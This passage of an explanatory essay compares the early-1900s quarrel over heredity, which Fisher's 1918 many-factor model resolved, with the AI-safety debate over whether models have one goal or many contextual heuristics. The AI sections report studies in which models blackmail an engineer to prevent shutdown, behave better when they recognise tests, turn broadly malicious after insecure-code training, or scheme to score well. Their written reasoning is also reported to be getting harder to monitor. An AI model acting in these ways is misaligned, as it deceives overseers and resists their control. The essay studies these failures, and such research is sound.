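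This is very close to the 79 per cent additive share that Fisher's formula gives for Pearson and Lee's families. Some of the agreement may be luck. The two populations lived about a century apart, and *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* warns that estimates from relatives can include "an unbounded amount of environmental confounding". But Fisher's additive share has held up far better than his limit of 5 per cent for the environment. The quarter of the variance that sequencing leaves unexplained includes measurement error and any genetic effects the method misses, but most of it could still be environmental.

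The newest studies have also found single variants with large effects, including a rare insertion that changes height by 3.79 cm per copy, reported by Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026) in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*. This is compatible with Fisher's theory, which only requires each factor to contribute little to the variance of the population. The insertion has a frequency of 0.014 per cent, so it contributes 2 × 0.00014 × 3.79², or about 0.004 square centimetres. A variant that changes height by only 2 mm contributes 0.02 if its two alleles are equally common, five times as much. Hawkes and colleagues also found that 64 of the 75 rarer variants they could confirm for height lie in the fifth of the genome where Yengo and colleagues' common variants cluster, which suggests that rare and common variants often affect the same genes.

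*Rare-variant genetic architecture of height in over 1.4 million individuals* (Kosmicki, Ganel and colleagues, 25 November 2026) reported rare variants affecting height in 207 genes. The average height difference is nearly 9 cm for the rarest variants in 17 of these genes and less than 2 mm for a common variant, according to Venzhega's (2026) report on the study in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. *Rare Genetic Variants Linked to Human Height Differences of Almost 7 Inches* (Nield, 2026) puts the largest differences at about 17 cm.

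Variants like these are too rare to disturb the smooth curve of heights in a population, but they could be obvious within a family. A parent with one copy passes it to about half the children. Siblings' heights otherwise have a standard deviation of about 4 cm, so a difference of 17 cm would divide them into two distinct groups, much like Mendel's tall and short peas.

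## Did Fisher reconcile the two sides, or did one side win?

Fisher later called the quarrel "one of the most needless controversies in the history of science". On that view, the two sides had misunderstood each other, and his 1918 calculations showed that both had been right. Some historians and philosophers think Fisher achieved a synthesis, joining the two theories as equals. Others think he achieved a reduction, using Mendelian theory to explain the biometricians' laws, which sounds more like a victory for the Mendelians.

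### Synthesis or reduction?

J. B. S. Haldane, who founded the mathematical theory of natural selection with Fisher and Sewall Wright, was already writing of a "synthesis" in 1938 and gave Fisher most of the credit. He was thinking mainly of methods. Most biologists had accepted Mendelism by then, but geneticists checking whether a particular Mendelian hypothesis fitted the facts had to use statistical tests that Pearson had invented. Provine's 1971 history also described a synthesis but divided the credit among Fisher, Haldane and Wright.

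Sarkar (2002), in *Evolutionary Theory in the 1920s*, rejects the label "synthesis" because a synthesis requires "epistemic parity", meaning that neither theory is more basic than the other. Fisher assumed that many Mendelian factors affect height and derived how closely relatives should resemble each other. Segregation can't be derived from the correlations, because many other mechanisms would also give a parental correlation near 0.5. Sarkar adds that borrowing Pearson's statistics is not enough for a synthesis, since by that standard biometry has merged with every science that uses statistics.

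This seems right about the laws, but Sarkar thinks the reduction was incomplete in two ways. Fisher recovered the geometric decline from one generation of ancestors to the next but not the exact form of the ancestral law. He also relied on false assumptions, which Sarkar lists as infinitely many factors, each acting independently and with the same negligible effect.

Fisher's model comes closer to the ancestral law than Sarkar suggests. Under random mating, it does imply that ancestors' weights fall geometrically with each generation back. But the correct weights differ from trait to trait, so the model cannot reproduce Galton's mistaken use of a single series for every trait.

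Sarkar's list of assumptions is also a little unfair to Fisher, who allowed factors to have unequal effects and whose basic formulas for parents and siblings hold for any number of factors. Independence and additivity are more serious idealisations. Punnett made a similar complaint when he refereed the paper, which Plutynski says reminded him of "weightless elephants on frictionless surfaces". But idealisations can be useful, as they are in physics, if relaxing them changes the answer little. That seems to be the case for height, since a simple sum of small effects predicts people's heights fairly well.

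A theory is not necessarily defeated when another theory explains it. Physicists can derive Boyle's law approximately from the motion of molecules, and engineers still use it. Similarly, the correlations Pearson had measured between relatives still held, and breeders went on using them. Mendelism had also changed, because Fisher's factors could have any degree of dominance. The peas that Weldon had cited against Mendel were therefore no longer exceptions.

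Sarkar finds a different synthesis in this period, in Haldane's *The Causes of Evolution* (1932), which combined the mathematics of selection with what T. H. Morgan's laboratory had learned about chromosomes. The mathematics relied on chromosomes to explain why factors segregate, but it also required the concept of fitness (roughly, how many offspring a type leaves), which nobody could get from studying chromosomes.

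### What was new in 1918?

By 1918 the idea that many factors could produce continuous variation was not new, and Yule and Weinberg had already derived correlations from Mendelian assumptions. Moran and Smith even credit Pearson with successfully explaining the correlations in 1909, although they think nobody cleared the matter up properly before Fisher.

Fisher's contribution was to work out many consequences of the idea for several kinds of relatives at once. Adjusting the degree of dominance to fit parents and children now also changed the predictions for siblings and cousins. This left less room to adjust Fisher's version than Yule's, which had been too flexible to test.

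The philosopher Margaret Morrison asks why Fisher succeeded where Pearson did not, given that both men were committed to biometric methods and Pearson's papers of 1904 and 1909 suggested the two theories were at least partly compatible. She thinks historians should look less at the two schools and more at the assumptions Pearson and Fisher made when modelling a Mendelian population.

Pearson and Fisher made very different assumptions. In 1904 Pearson specified his factors in detail, and when the resulting correlation turned out too low, he took this as evidence against Mendelism in general. Fisher left the details open and asked what would follow whatever they were. In 1922 he compared the study of natural selection to the theory of gases, in which physicists can derive general laws while assuming very little about individual molecules. With this approach, he did not need to know how many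 factors affect height or which ones they are.

Morrison's explanation works well for 1904 but less well for 1909, when Pearson knew of a Mendelian correlation of 1/2 and still would not commit himself. By then he doubted that segregation was complete in most traits. No derivation could have removed that doubt, because Fisher's results also assume Mendelian inheritance.

### Were there two sides at all?

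Shan argues that historians should stop dividing the participants into Mendelians and biometricians, because the division hides how much their views varied. Weldon, supposedly the arch-biometrician, told an audience in 1905 that he was aiming at a theory in which the Galtonian and Mendelian views "will be reconciled". Much of the important work happened outside the British quarrel. Walter Sutton in America and Theodor Boveri in Germany independently proposed that chromosomes carry the hereditary factors. Johannsen developed his distinction between genotype and phenotype partly in response to criticism from Pearson and Weldon, but belonged to neither camp.

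Shan argues that even a loose label such as "biometrician" needs some core of shared doctrine, which both schools lacked. Shan is responding to the objection that Yule and Weldon could both be called biometricians, just as we call the chemists Joseph Priestley and Henry Cavendish phlogistonists. Priestley and Cavendish held different versions of the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston.

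This is a good reason not to ask which team won, but it does not affect the question of reduction, which is a relation between claims, whoever holds them. "Each germ cell carries one of the two alleles" and "the correlation between father and son is about 0.5" are definite enough that the second can be derived from the first with some added assumptions. Shan also does not deny that there was a debate.

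In *Darwinians at War* (1992), Nordmann argues that Bateson, Pearson and Weldon were all Darwinians who disagreed legitimately about how to continue Darwin's work, and rejects the idea that their dispute was a mistake. The philosopher David Hull had called the years of dispute an "inexplicable embarrassment", and many historians blamed Bateson's supposed hostility to Darwin. Nordmann points out that Bateson accepted natural selection and said he wanted to pursue Darwin's problems by Darwin's methods. If Nordmann is right, a proof that the two sides' laws of heredity are compatible could settle only part of the argument.

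### How the five questions came out

The question of whether heritable variation is continuous was badly posed, because discrete factors can produce continuous traits. Fisher's work dissolved this part of the dispute. The outcome was still not quite even, because De Vries, Bateson and Johannsen had all tended to think, as Porter notes, that small, continuous variations were not inherited, and they were wrong.

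The two sides' views on ancestors were also compatible once Galton's fixed shares for each generation were dropped. Grandparents can help a breeder predict offspring, as the biometricians held, without having any direct influence of their own.

The Mendelians won outright on the purity of the germ cells. Alleles occasionally mutate, and the two copies of a gene sometimes exchange pieces, but they do not blend. The proof came from crosses, not from Fisher's 1918 paper, whose formulas depend on alleles not blending.

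The biometricians came out ahead on evolution, largely thanks to Mendel. Fisher began *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) with the old problem that blending inheritance would require a huge supply of new variation in every generation. According to Elliott (2019), in *The Evolution of Biological Theories*, Darwin looked for the source of this variation in changes of climate and food, but saw that these would hardly explain how much domesticated species vary. With Mendelian inheritance the variation lasts, so a small supply of mutations (new alleles) is enough, and selection has time to work on small differences.

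Fisher also argued that small mutations are more likely to be useful. Imagine an animal as a point in space, with one dimension for each trait that affects its survival, at some distance from the ideal combination of traits. A mutation moves the animal a distance r in a random direction, and helps if it leaves the animal closer to the ideal. A very small step has almost an even chance of helping. A large step will probably miss, and a step of more than twice the distance to the ideal can only do harm. If d is twice that distance, the chance that a mutation helps an animal with three traits is

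½(1 − r/d)

and the chance falls much faster when there are more traits:

| Size of the step (r/d) | Chance of helping, 3 traits | Chance of helping, 100 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 25% | Less than one in a million |

Fisher compared this to focusing a microscope. If the image is already nearly sharp, a tiny random turn of the screw has about an even chance of improving it, and a big one will almost certainly make it worse.

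Selection on small differences can also work fairly quickly. If each copy of an allele has a 1 per cent reproductive advantage, the allele will rise from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations. H. T. J. Norton had calculated in 1915 that even weak selection can act surprisingly fast, in a table published in a book by the Mendelian Punnett. Sarkar credits Haldane with showing in the 1920s that this holds under a wide range of conditions.

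In 1983 Motoo Kimura pointed out a gap in Fisher's argument for small mutations. A new allele with a very small advantage will usually disappear by chance before it can spread, so medium-sized mutations may contribute more than the smallest ones. H. Allen Orr calculated in 1998 that a population approaching an ideal should typically take a few fairly large steps and then many small ones. New plant species can also arise in a single jump, when a plant's chromosomes double. The biometricians were therefore right about the usual course of evolution but not about every case, and biologists no longer think that species need Bateson's jumps to be distinct.

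Whether science should describe regularities or look for mechanisms is still an open question. Fisher did some of both, explaining the biometricians' regularities with a mechanism. But he did not identify any of the factors that affect height, which Bateson would have found unsatisfying. Animal breeders still predict offspring from family records, while other biologists spend years studying what one gene does. Fisher's work gave neither group a reason to stop, because they want to know different things.

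### What happened to Weldon's objection?

Weldon also objected that the effect of a hereditary factor depends on the organism's other factors and the conditions in which the organism develops. In *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), Radick argues that genetics might have been built around this idea if Weldon had lived to publish his book. Instead, Bateson's simpler view prevailed, and people learned to think of genes as determining traits.

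Jamieson and Radick's *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum* (2017) uses phenylketonuria as an example of what the simpler picture leaves out. People with phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. The condition is inherited according to Mendel's rules and can cause severe intellectual disability, but a child who avoids phenylalanine from birth can escape this harm. The same alleles therefore have very different effects depending on diet.

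Fisher's equation V = A + D + E has no term for interactions between genes and environments. It treats the environment as adding to or subtracting from a person's height regardless of that person's alleles. It accounts for context only in that an allele's average effect depends on which other alleles are common in the population. Later geneticists added terms for interactions between genes and environments. Fisher reconciled Pearson's measurements with Mendel's factors, but he hardly addressed Weldon's objection about context.

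It is disputed whether anything was lost when Mendelism won. Jamieson and Radick acknowledge that Morgan and his students wrote in 1915 that every trait results from hereditary factors reacting with each other and with the environment, but they complain that Morgan's group said so once and then moved on. Elliott replies to Radick that biologists had good reasons to prefer Mendelism, and that later Mendelians could have answered Weldon's arguments. The idea of hereditary particles provided most of Mendelism's explanatory power, and Mendelians soon qualified their claims about dominance. I think this explains why Mendelism won but only partly answers Radick, who is also concerned with what the winners chose to emphasise.

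Radick and Jamieson tried to test whether the emphasis matters. In 2013 they taught 28 students at the University of Leeds an introductory genetics course written as if Weldon had won. The first lecture set out the many causes of heart disease and asked the students what "the gene for" it might be. The lectures never mentioned Mendel or his peas. A comparison group of 28 took the university's usual course, which starts with Mendel. Both groups answered a questionnaire before and after, on which a lower score meant less belief that genes determine traits:

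| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weldonian course | −3.87 | −6.75 |
| Usual course | −4.46 | −4.29 |

The fall in the Weldonian group was statistically significant, and the change in the other group was not. But the Weldonian students were second-years in the humanities who had volunteered for nine extra lectures, while the others were first-year biologists taking a much longer course for credit. The two courses had different teachers, and the questionnaire scored poorly on a standard check of whether its questions measure the same thing. Jamieson and Radick list most of these problems themselves. Endersby (2025), in a review titled *Gregory Radick, Disputed Inheritance*, concludes that the differences make it "all but impossible" to learn anything about the effect of Weldon's ideas.

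Even a flawless experiment on how a course affects students today could not show that Weldon's programme would have produced good research in 1910, when Mendelians could predict the results of crosses and Weldon's theory was an unfinished manuscript. Freethought Blogs' *Mendel vs. Weldon, a pointless rematch* (2016), written by a biology teacher, questions whether the approach is useful even in the classroom. Radick's claim about what genetics neglected is fairly convincing, but the claim that history nearly went the other way is much harder to support.

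### What made the resolution possible?

Several people before Fisher had suggested that both theories might be true. He got further because, by 1918, three conditions had been met and the fourth had been partly met.

Both sides accepted the measurements, since Fisher supported Mendel with correlations that Pearson and Lee had published, and Pearson could hardly reject them. The quality of the data mattered as much as the agreement, because Pearson's faulty 1904 model would have fitted Galton's figures.

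Breeding experiments on peas, campions and fowls had independently established that each parent passes on one of its two copies of a hereditary factor. The halves and quarters in Fisher's formulas come from this rule, which he was not free to change. If he had invented hereditary factors to explain height, a good fit would have meant little, because he had as many unknown quantities as correlations.

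Fisher could also derive the population-level statistics from Mendelian inheritance in individuals. Richardson and Darbishire had offered no such calculation, so nobody could test whether they were right.

Finally, Fisher's derivation gave the first rule connecting dominance, which the Mendelians had studied, to the extra resemblance between siblings, which the biometricians had measured. The rule's prediction was only a weak test of the many-factor theory in 1918, because a shared home can also make siblings more alike. Geneticists later tested the theory more rigorously by searching for the factors themselves, and they found thousands.

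## Do AI systems have one goal or many contextual heuristics?

AI safety researchers disagree about what motivates AI systems, and their dispute broadly resembles the one over heredity. Some hold a unified-goal account, in which a system pursues a single goal, or one stable set of preferences, in every situation. Others prefer a contextual-heuristics account, in which behaviour comes from many learned tendencies that each respond to particular situations. The difference matters because the two kinds of system would fail in different ways. A capable system with one bad goal might pursue it patiently and hide it from its developers. A system with many loosely connected habits would be more likely to fail erratically, and correcting one habit might leave the rest unchanged.

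Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing (pre-training). They then adjust it to answer questions and carry out tasks the way they want (post-training). Nobody writes a goal into the model directly at either stage, so researchers have to infer its goals or habits from its behaviour and, to a limited extent, from its internal workings.

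### What the two accounts predict

An AI agent, a model that can operate software as well as write text, might book travel for a company's staff, usually through one airline's website. If the website goes down, an agent with the goal of getting people to their meetings should look for another way to get them there, such as a different airline or a train, even if it never did this in training. An agent that has only learned a series of steps may reload the page repeatedly, give up, or fall back on an unrelated habit such as apologising.

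The accounts also differ on how changes that leave the stakes the same should affect behavior. Rewording a request should make little difference to an agent with one goal, but it may trigger a different heuristic in a system with many. Retraining a system in one setting should change its behavior everywhere if it alters the system's only goal, but mainly in similar settings if it alters one heuristic.

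Both accounts come in degrees, which makes these predictions less distinct. An agent that had learned the heuristic "if a step fails, try something else" would cope quite well with a broken website. An agent with a single goal may also be bad at pursuing it.

The unified-goal account owes much of its current form to a 2019 paper on learned optimisation by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training is a search for a model that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues argued that this search could produce a model that itself searches for the actions that best serve an internal objective. That objective might differ from the one the developers intended. If both objectives lead to the same actions throughout training, the scores are the same too, and the difference appears only when circumstances change.

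Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, at first to explain human values. They started from the idea that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it. A toddler who grabs a carton of juice and enjoys the taste becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. Many such episodes create "shards" of value, each most active in situations like those that formed it. Shards can develop beyond simple reflexes and become sophisticated enough to make plans.

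### The persona view

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, take an intermediate view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They point out that predicting text often requires modelling the people in it. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. After pre-training, a model is therefore something like an author with a vast cast of characters. Post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character.

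A character's traits tend to carry across situations, so someone who lies to customers will probably lie to colleagues too. In this respect the persona view resembles the unified-goal account. But the context can still lead the model to play other characters. Marks and colleagues describe experiments by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. Emotional conversations could push a model away from the Assistant end of this direction, and it then behaved less like the Assistant.

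| Test | One goal | Many heuristics | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual means is blocked | Finds another route to the same end | Repeats the step, stops or switches to another habit | Does what the character would do |
| The wording changes but the stakes do not | Little change | Possibly a large change | Little change, unless the wording suggests another character |
| Developers retrain it on a narrow task | Change everywhere, if the goal changes | Change mainly in similar tasks | Change wherever the affected trait matters |

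Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model could have alien goals of its own and merely act the part. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. They also describe a case in between, where a model rewarded in post-training for keeping users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

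One of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with the operating-system extreme. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and assign a pleasant task for heads or a harmful one for tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. In one version, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, it also favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the model before post-training gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the user's text.

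### Do models have consistent preferences?

The most direct evidence that AI systems have one goal comes from asking models to choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

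They then tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome x a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because models do not always answer the same way, each utility was a normal curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such numbers predict a model's choices, the more its preferences form a single ranking.

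The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

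These results are good evidence that large models don't answer such questions at random, but weaker evidence that they have a single goal. Suppose a model has a hundred or so tendencies, such as favouring outcomes that save lives or favouring familiar things, and each raises or lowers an outcome's score by a few points. The total scores would rank all 500 outcomes without any cycles. Consistent choices show that a model weighs things in a stable way when the questions come in one format, which a sum of many heuristics can do as well as a single goal.

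The method also removes some inconsistency before measuring it. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. This is a sensible way to cancel a bias towards the first option, but a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent between the two outcomes instead of inconsistent.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether models value means for the sake of their ends. Mazeika and colleagues devised 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad result with different probabilities. Larger models valued the starting situations more closely in line with their likely results. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, so the models were probably relying on what they knew about how the world works. But the models only stated preferences, and they faced no obstacles to the outcome they preferred.

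### How much does the format matter?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied two details of format that should not matter: whether the answer options ran from most to least or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. All five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human averages of the 15 countries in the data. Reversing the options could therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

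They also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not hold up in a case study where a model's response options included indifference. This is a serious objection to forced choices. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" may pick the same one every time because of a trivial difference, which then looks like a firm preference.

Still, people with strong goals can have flimsy opinions on survey questions. If a system cared about only one thing, and none of the 180 questions touched on it, the order of the options might well decide its answers. The surveys count against the idea that models hold a settled view on everything, but the unified-goal account doesn't depend on that idea. The surveys also fit the persona view slightly poorly, because when Khan and colleagues tried to make models answer as people from particular cultures would, even carefully optimised prompts produced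 erratic answers unlike those of real respondents.

The values an AI expresses also vary in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 real conversations to place Claude's replies on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. The values differed between versions of Claude and between languages. Some of this variation may reflect good judgment, since a consistent character would presumably be gentler with a grieving user than with a programmer, and speakers of different languages may bring different problems.

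### Are failures systematic or random?

If an AI system pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to divide errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error due to variance is the "error-incoherence". Suppose a model writes a piece of code ten times and seven versions pass a test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09, the variance is 0.21, and the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70 per cent. A model that failed every time would have an error-incoherence of zero.

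The team ran Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. This was partly because those questions were harder, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more erratic ones on the hardest, though the second effect was less clear. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

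Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a bad goal. But behaving randomly is different from having many heuristics. A set of rigid rules could produce the same answer every time, and a chess player whose only aim is to win still blunders unpredictably.

Their own artificial experiment illustrates the second possibility. They trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, so there was only one objective to learn. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger models learned the objective better, and most of their remaining error came from failing to follow the steps towards it reliably. High variance is therefore compatible with a single goal and poor execution. Averaging several answers from an OpenAI model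 reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, but an agent cannot use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

The programming and science tasks also had correct answers that the models had, in effect, learned to aim for. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to make up most of the error as models improve.

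### When narrow training has broad effects

Retraining is a better test than questioning because the accounts disagree about how far a change in behaviour should spread. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. As Marks and colleagues recount, the model then began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment ("misaligned" means in conflict with what developers intend).

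If training on insecure code had taught the model only a heuristic for writing bad code, the effect should have been limited to code. The persona view explains fairly naturally why it spread further, because a person who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. It also explains why the effect disappears when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, since writing the same code on request is no sign of malice. A simple unified-goal account has more trouble here, since it would have to explain why a few words in the request decide whether the goal changes.

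Evidence from inside the models also supports this. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and others on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which found that one pattern of internal activity controlled the effect more than any other. Strengthening the pattern made the model's behaviour worse, and suppressing it made the behaviour better. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so the training had apparently reactivated something the model had already learned.

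Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow training was broad but differed from question to question. Training shifted the models' internal activity in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions, as expected if a single trait had changed. But the models' internal response to a question before training helped to predict how badly they would answer it afterwards. A general change in character and older, question-specific tendencies both seem to have affected their answers.

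### When good training spreads and when it does not

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the spread of good behaviour. Their main tests put a model in fictional situations where it could get its way by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar situations in which an AI declines the temptation, then tried other kinds of material. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

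| Training material | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining them, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is surprising because material in which a human faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice worked as well as 28 times as much material modelled on the test. It also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included imitations of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

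Training on near-copies of the test thus seems to have taught something like a heuristic for similar situations, while training on the advice seems to have changed something more general. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons mattered more than the actions. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 19 per cent when they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's published principles for its character. They say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

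Two other results support the persona view. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the stakes were the same. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. But the training did not tie the model completely to its character. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

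In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to correct ten faults one at a time, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models more than four times as large. But the improvement carried over mostly within a single fault, so training against deception reduced deception in other settings. This doesn't show whether the same training would also make a model less prone to blackmail.

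In December 2026 Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was summarising experience at Anthropic, not reporting an experiment, but is one of the three people who proposed the persona view. The two positions are compatible, because a model may have a broad character that a particular round of training leaves mostly unchanged while adding a new habit.

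### Why behaviour can fit both accounts

Either one goal or many contextual heuristics can explain any finite set of observations if the explanation may be as complicated as necessary. After a hundred tests, one can always write a hundred rules that match the results, or invent an elaborate goal that all hundred actions serve. The two accounts become testable only when their supporters keep them simple and commit to predictions about new situations. Even then, a test is informative only if the simple goal and the simple rules would lead to different actions, which they seldom do in situations similar to those in training.

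The blackmail scenario shows that a model can scheme on behalf of a goal it has just received, but not that it carries one goal from situation to situation. The scenario looks like a good test of the unified-goal account because it blocks the usual means to an end. In one version, the model learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they had to stop the shutdown because it would prevent them from serving their goal, as the unified-goal account predicts. But that goal, serving American interests, came from the instructions at the start of the scenario.

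The other accounts can explain the same behaviour. An affair, a deadline and a threatened machine are typical of thrillers, and could trigger tendencies that the model learned from that genre. Kutasov and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs in such stories usually do. Tests that force a conflict between goals and habits tend to involve unusual situations, and these often appear in the fiction a model was trained on.

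Models can also recognise tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that this was largely because the model could tell it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A system with a hidden goal would have good reason to behave well while its developers were watching. A system that had simply learned to be careful whenever a situation looked like a test would behave well too. Both would get the same scores, although the system with the hidden goal would be far more dangerous.

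Looking inside a model can help. Mazeika and colleagues could read a large model's preferences from its internal activity almost as accurately as from its choices, but a model can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. Wang's experiment on GPT-4o is more informative because changing the internal pattern changed the behaviour. Such methods are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their decisions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

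## Could the accounts of AI motivation be reconciled as those of heredity were?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the disputes over heredity and AI motivation. The nearest work is about AI models' capabilities rather than their motivation. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies population genetics to AI models that learn from earlier models. Training a new model on the average of its parents' outputs resembles blending inheritance and wastes the benefit of having several parents. Merging models in a way that keeps each parent's strongest contribution avoids this, and merged language models outperformed all their parents. *Value systematization*, an essay on how an AI's values might become unified, uses examples from physics instead, such as Newton's mechanics becoming a special case of general relativity. The comparison with heredity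 is therefore an untested hypothesis.

### Goals as sums of heuristics

The proposal is that an AI system's goal-like behaviour is the combined effect of many heuristics, as a person's height is the combined effect of many factors. Each heuristic applies in certain situations and makes some outcomes slightly more likely. If enough of them favour the same outcome, the system will bring it about so reliably that an observer will credit it with a goal, even if no part of the system represents that goal.

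A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose a system chooses between outcomes A and B. Each active heuristic independently favours A with probability 0.6, the majority decides, and ties split evenly. With four active heuristics, the chance that three or four favour A is 0.475. The chance of a tie is 0.346, and half of those go to A, so the system chooses A about 65 per cent of the time.

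| Active heuristics | How often the system chooses A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 100 | 98% |

This system would look single-minded in situations that trigger many heuristics and erratic in situations that trigger few. Observers might therefore disagree about whether it had one goal or a jumble of habits, depending on whether they had seen it handle familiar tasks or strange ones.

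In the example, combining the heuristics amplifies a preference for A but does not explain where the preference comes from. If each heuristic favoured A with probability 0.5, a hundred of them would still choose A only half the time. The obvious explanation for a shared preference is that training rewarded A. A supporter of the unified-goal account could reasonably reply that this shared preference is itself the goal.

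The pattern in the table is also weak evidence for the proposal. A system with a single goal would probably pursue it well in situations it had practised and badly elsewhere, which would produce much the same pattern. Galton's bell curve was equally weak evidence about its causes.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines the two accounts in another way. It describes an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what the AI does. A pattern can be as narrow as grabbing any rubbish in view or as general as choosing whatever action will earn the most reward. Reinforcement learning scores the AI's actions and gives more influence to the patterns that lead to high scores. One system can therefore contain both broad goals and narrow heuristics.

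They illustrate this with a coding agent whose score depends on passing tests and on a rating from another model. An agent that wanted a high score for its own sake would do well in training. So would a "schemer", which wants something else in the long run, such as power, and scores well so that its developers will deploy it, or a "kludge", which has a bundle of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and flattering the rater, in the right proportions.

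Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect something more unified than a kludge. When training presents an unfamiliar task, the agent may have no heuristic that fits it. A general motivation can still guide the agent's action, and if the action scores well, training strengthens that motivation. But they also give reasons why heuristics might persist. Developers may use so few scoring methods that one narrow motivation for each is enough. Heuristics are also quicker to apply than reasoning from a distant goal, and training rarely continues until behaviour is optimal.

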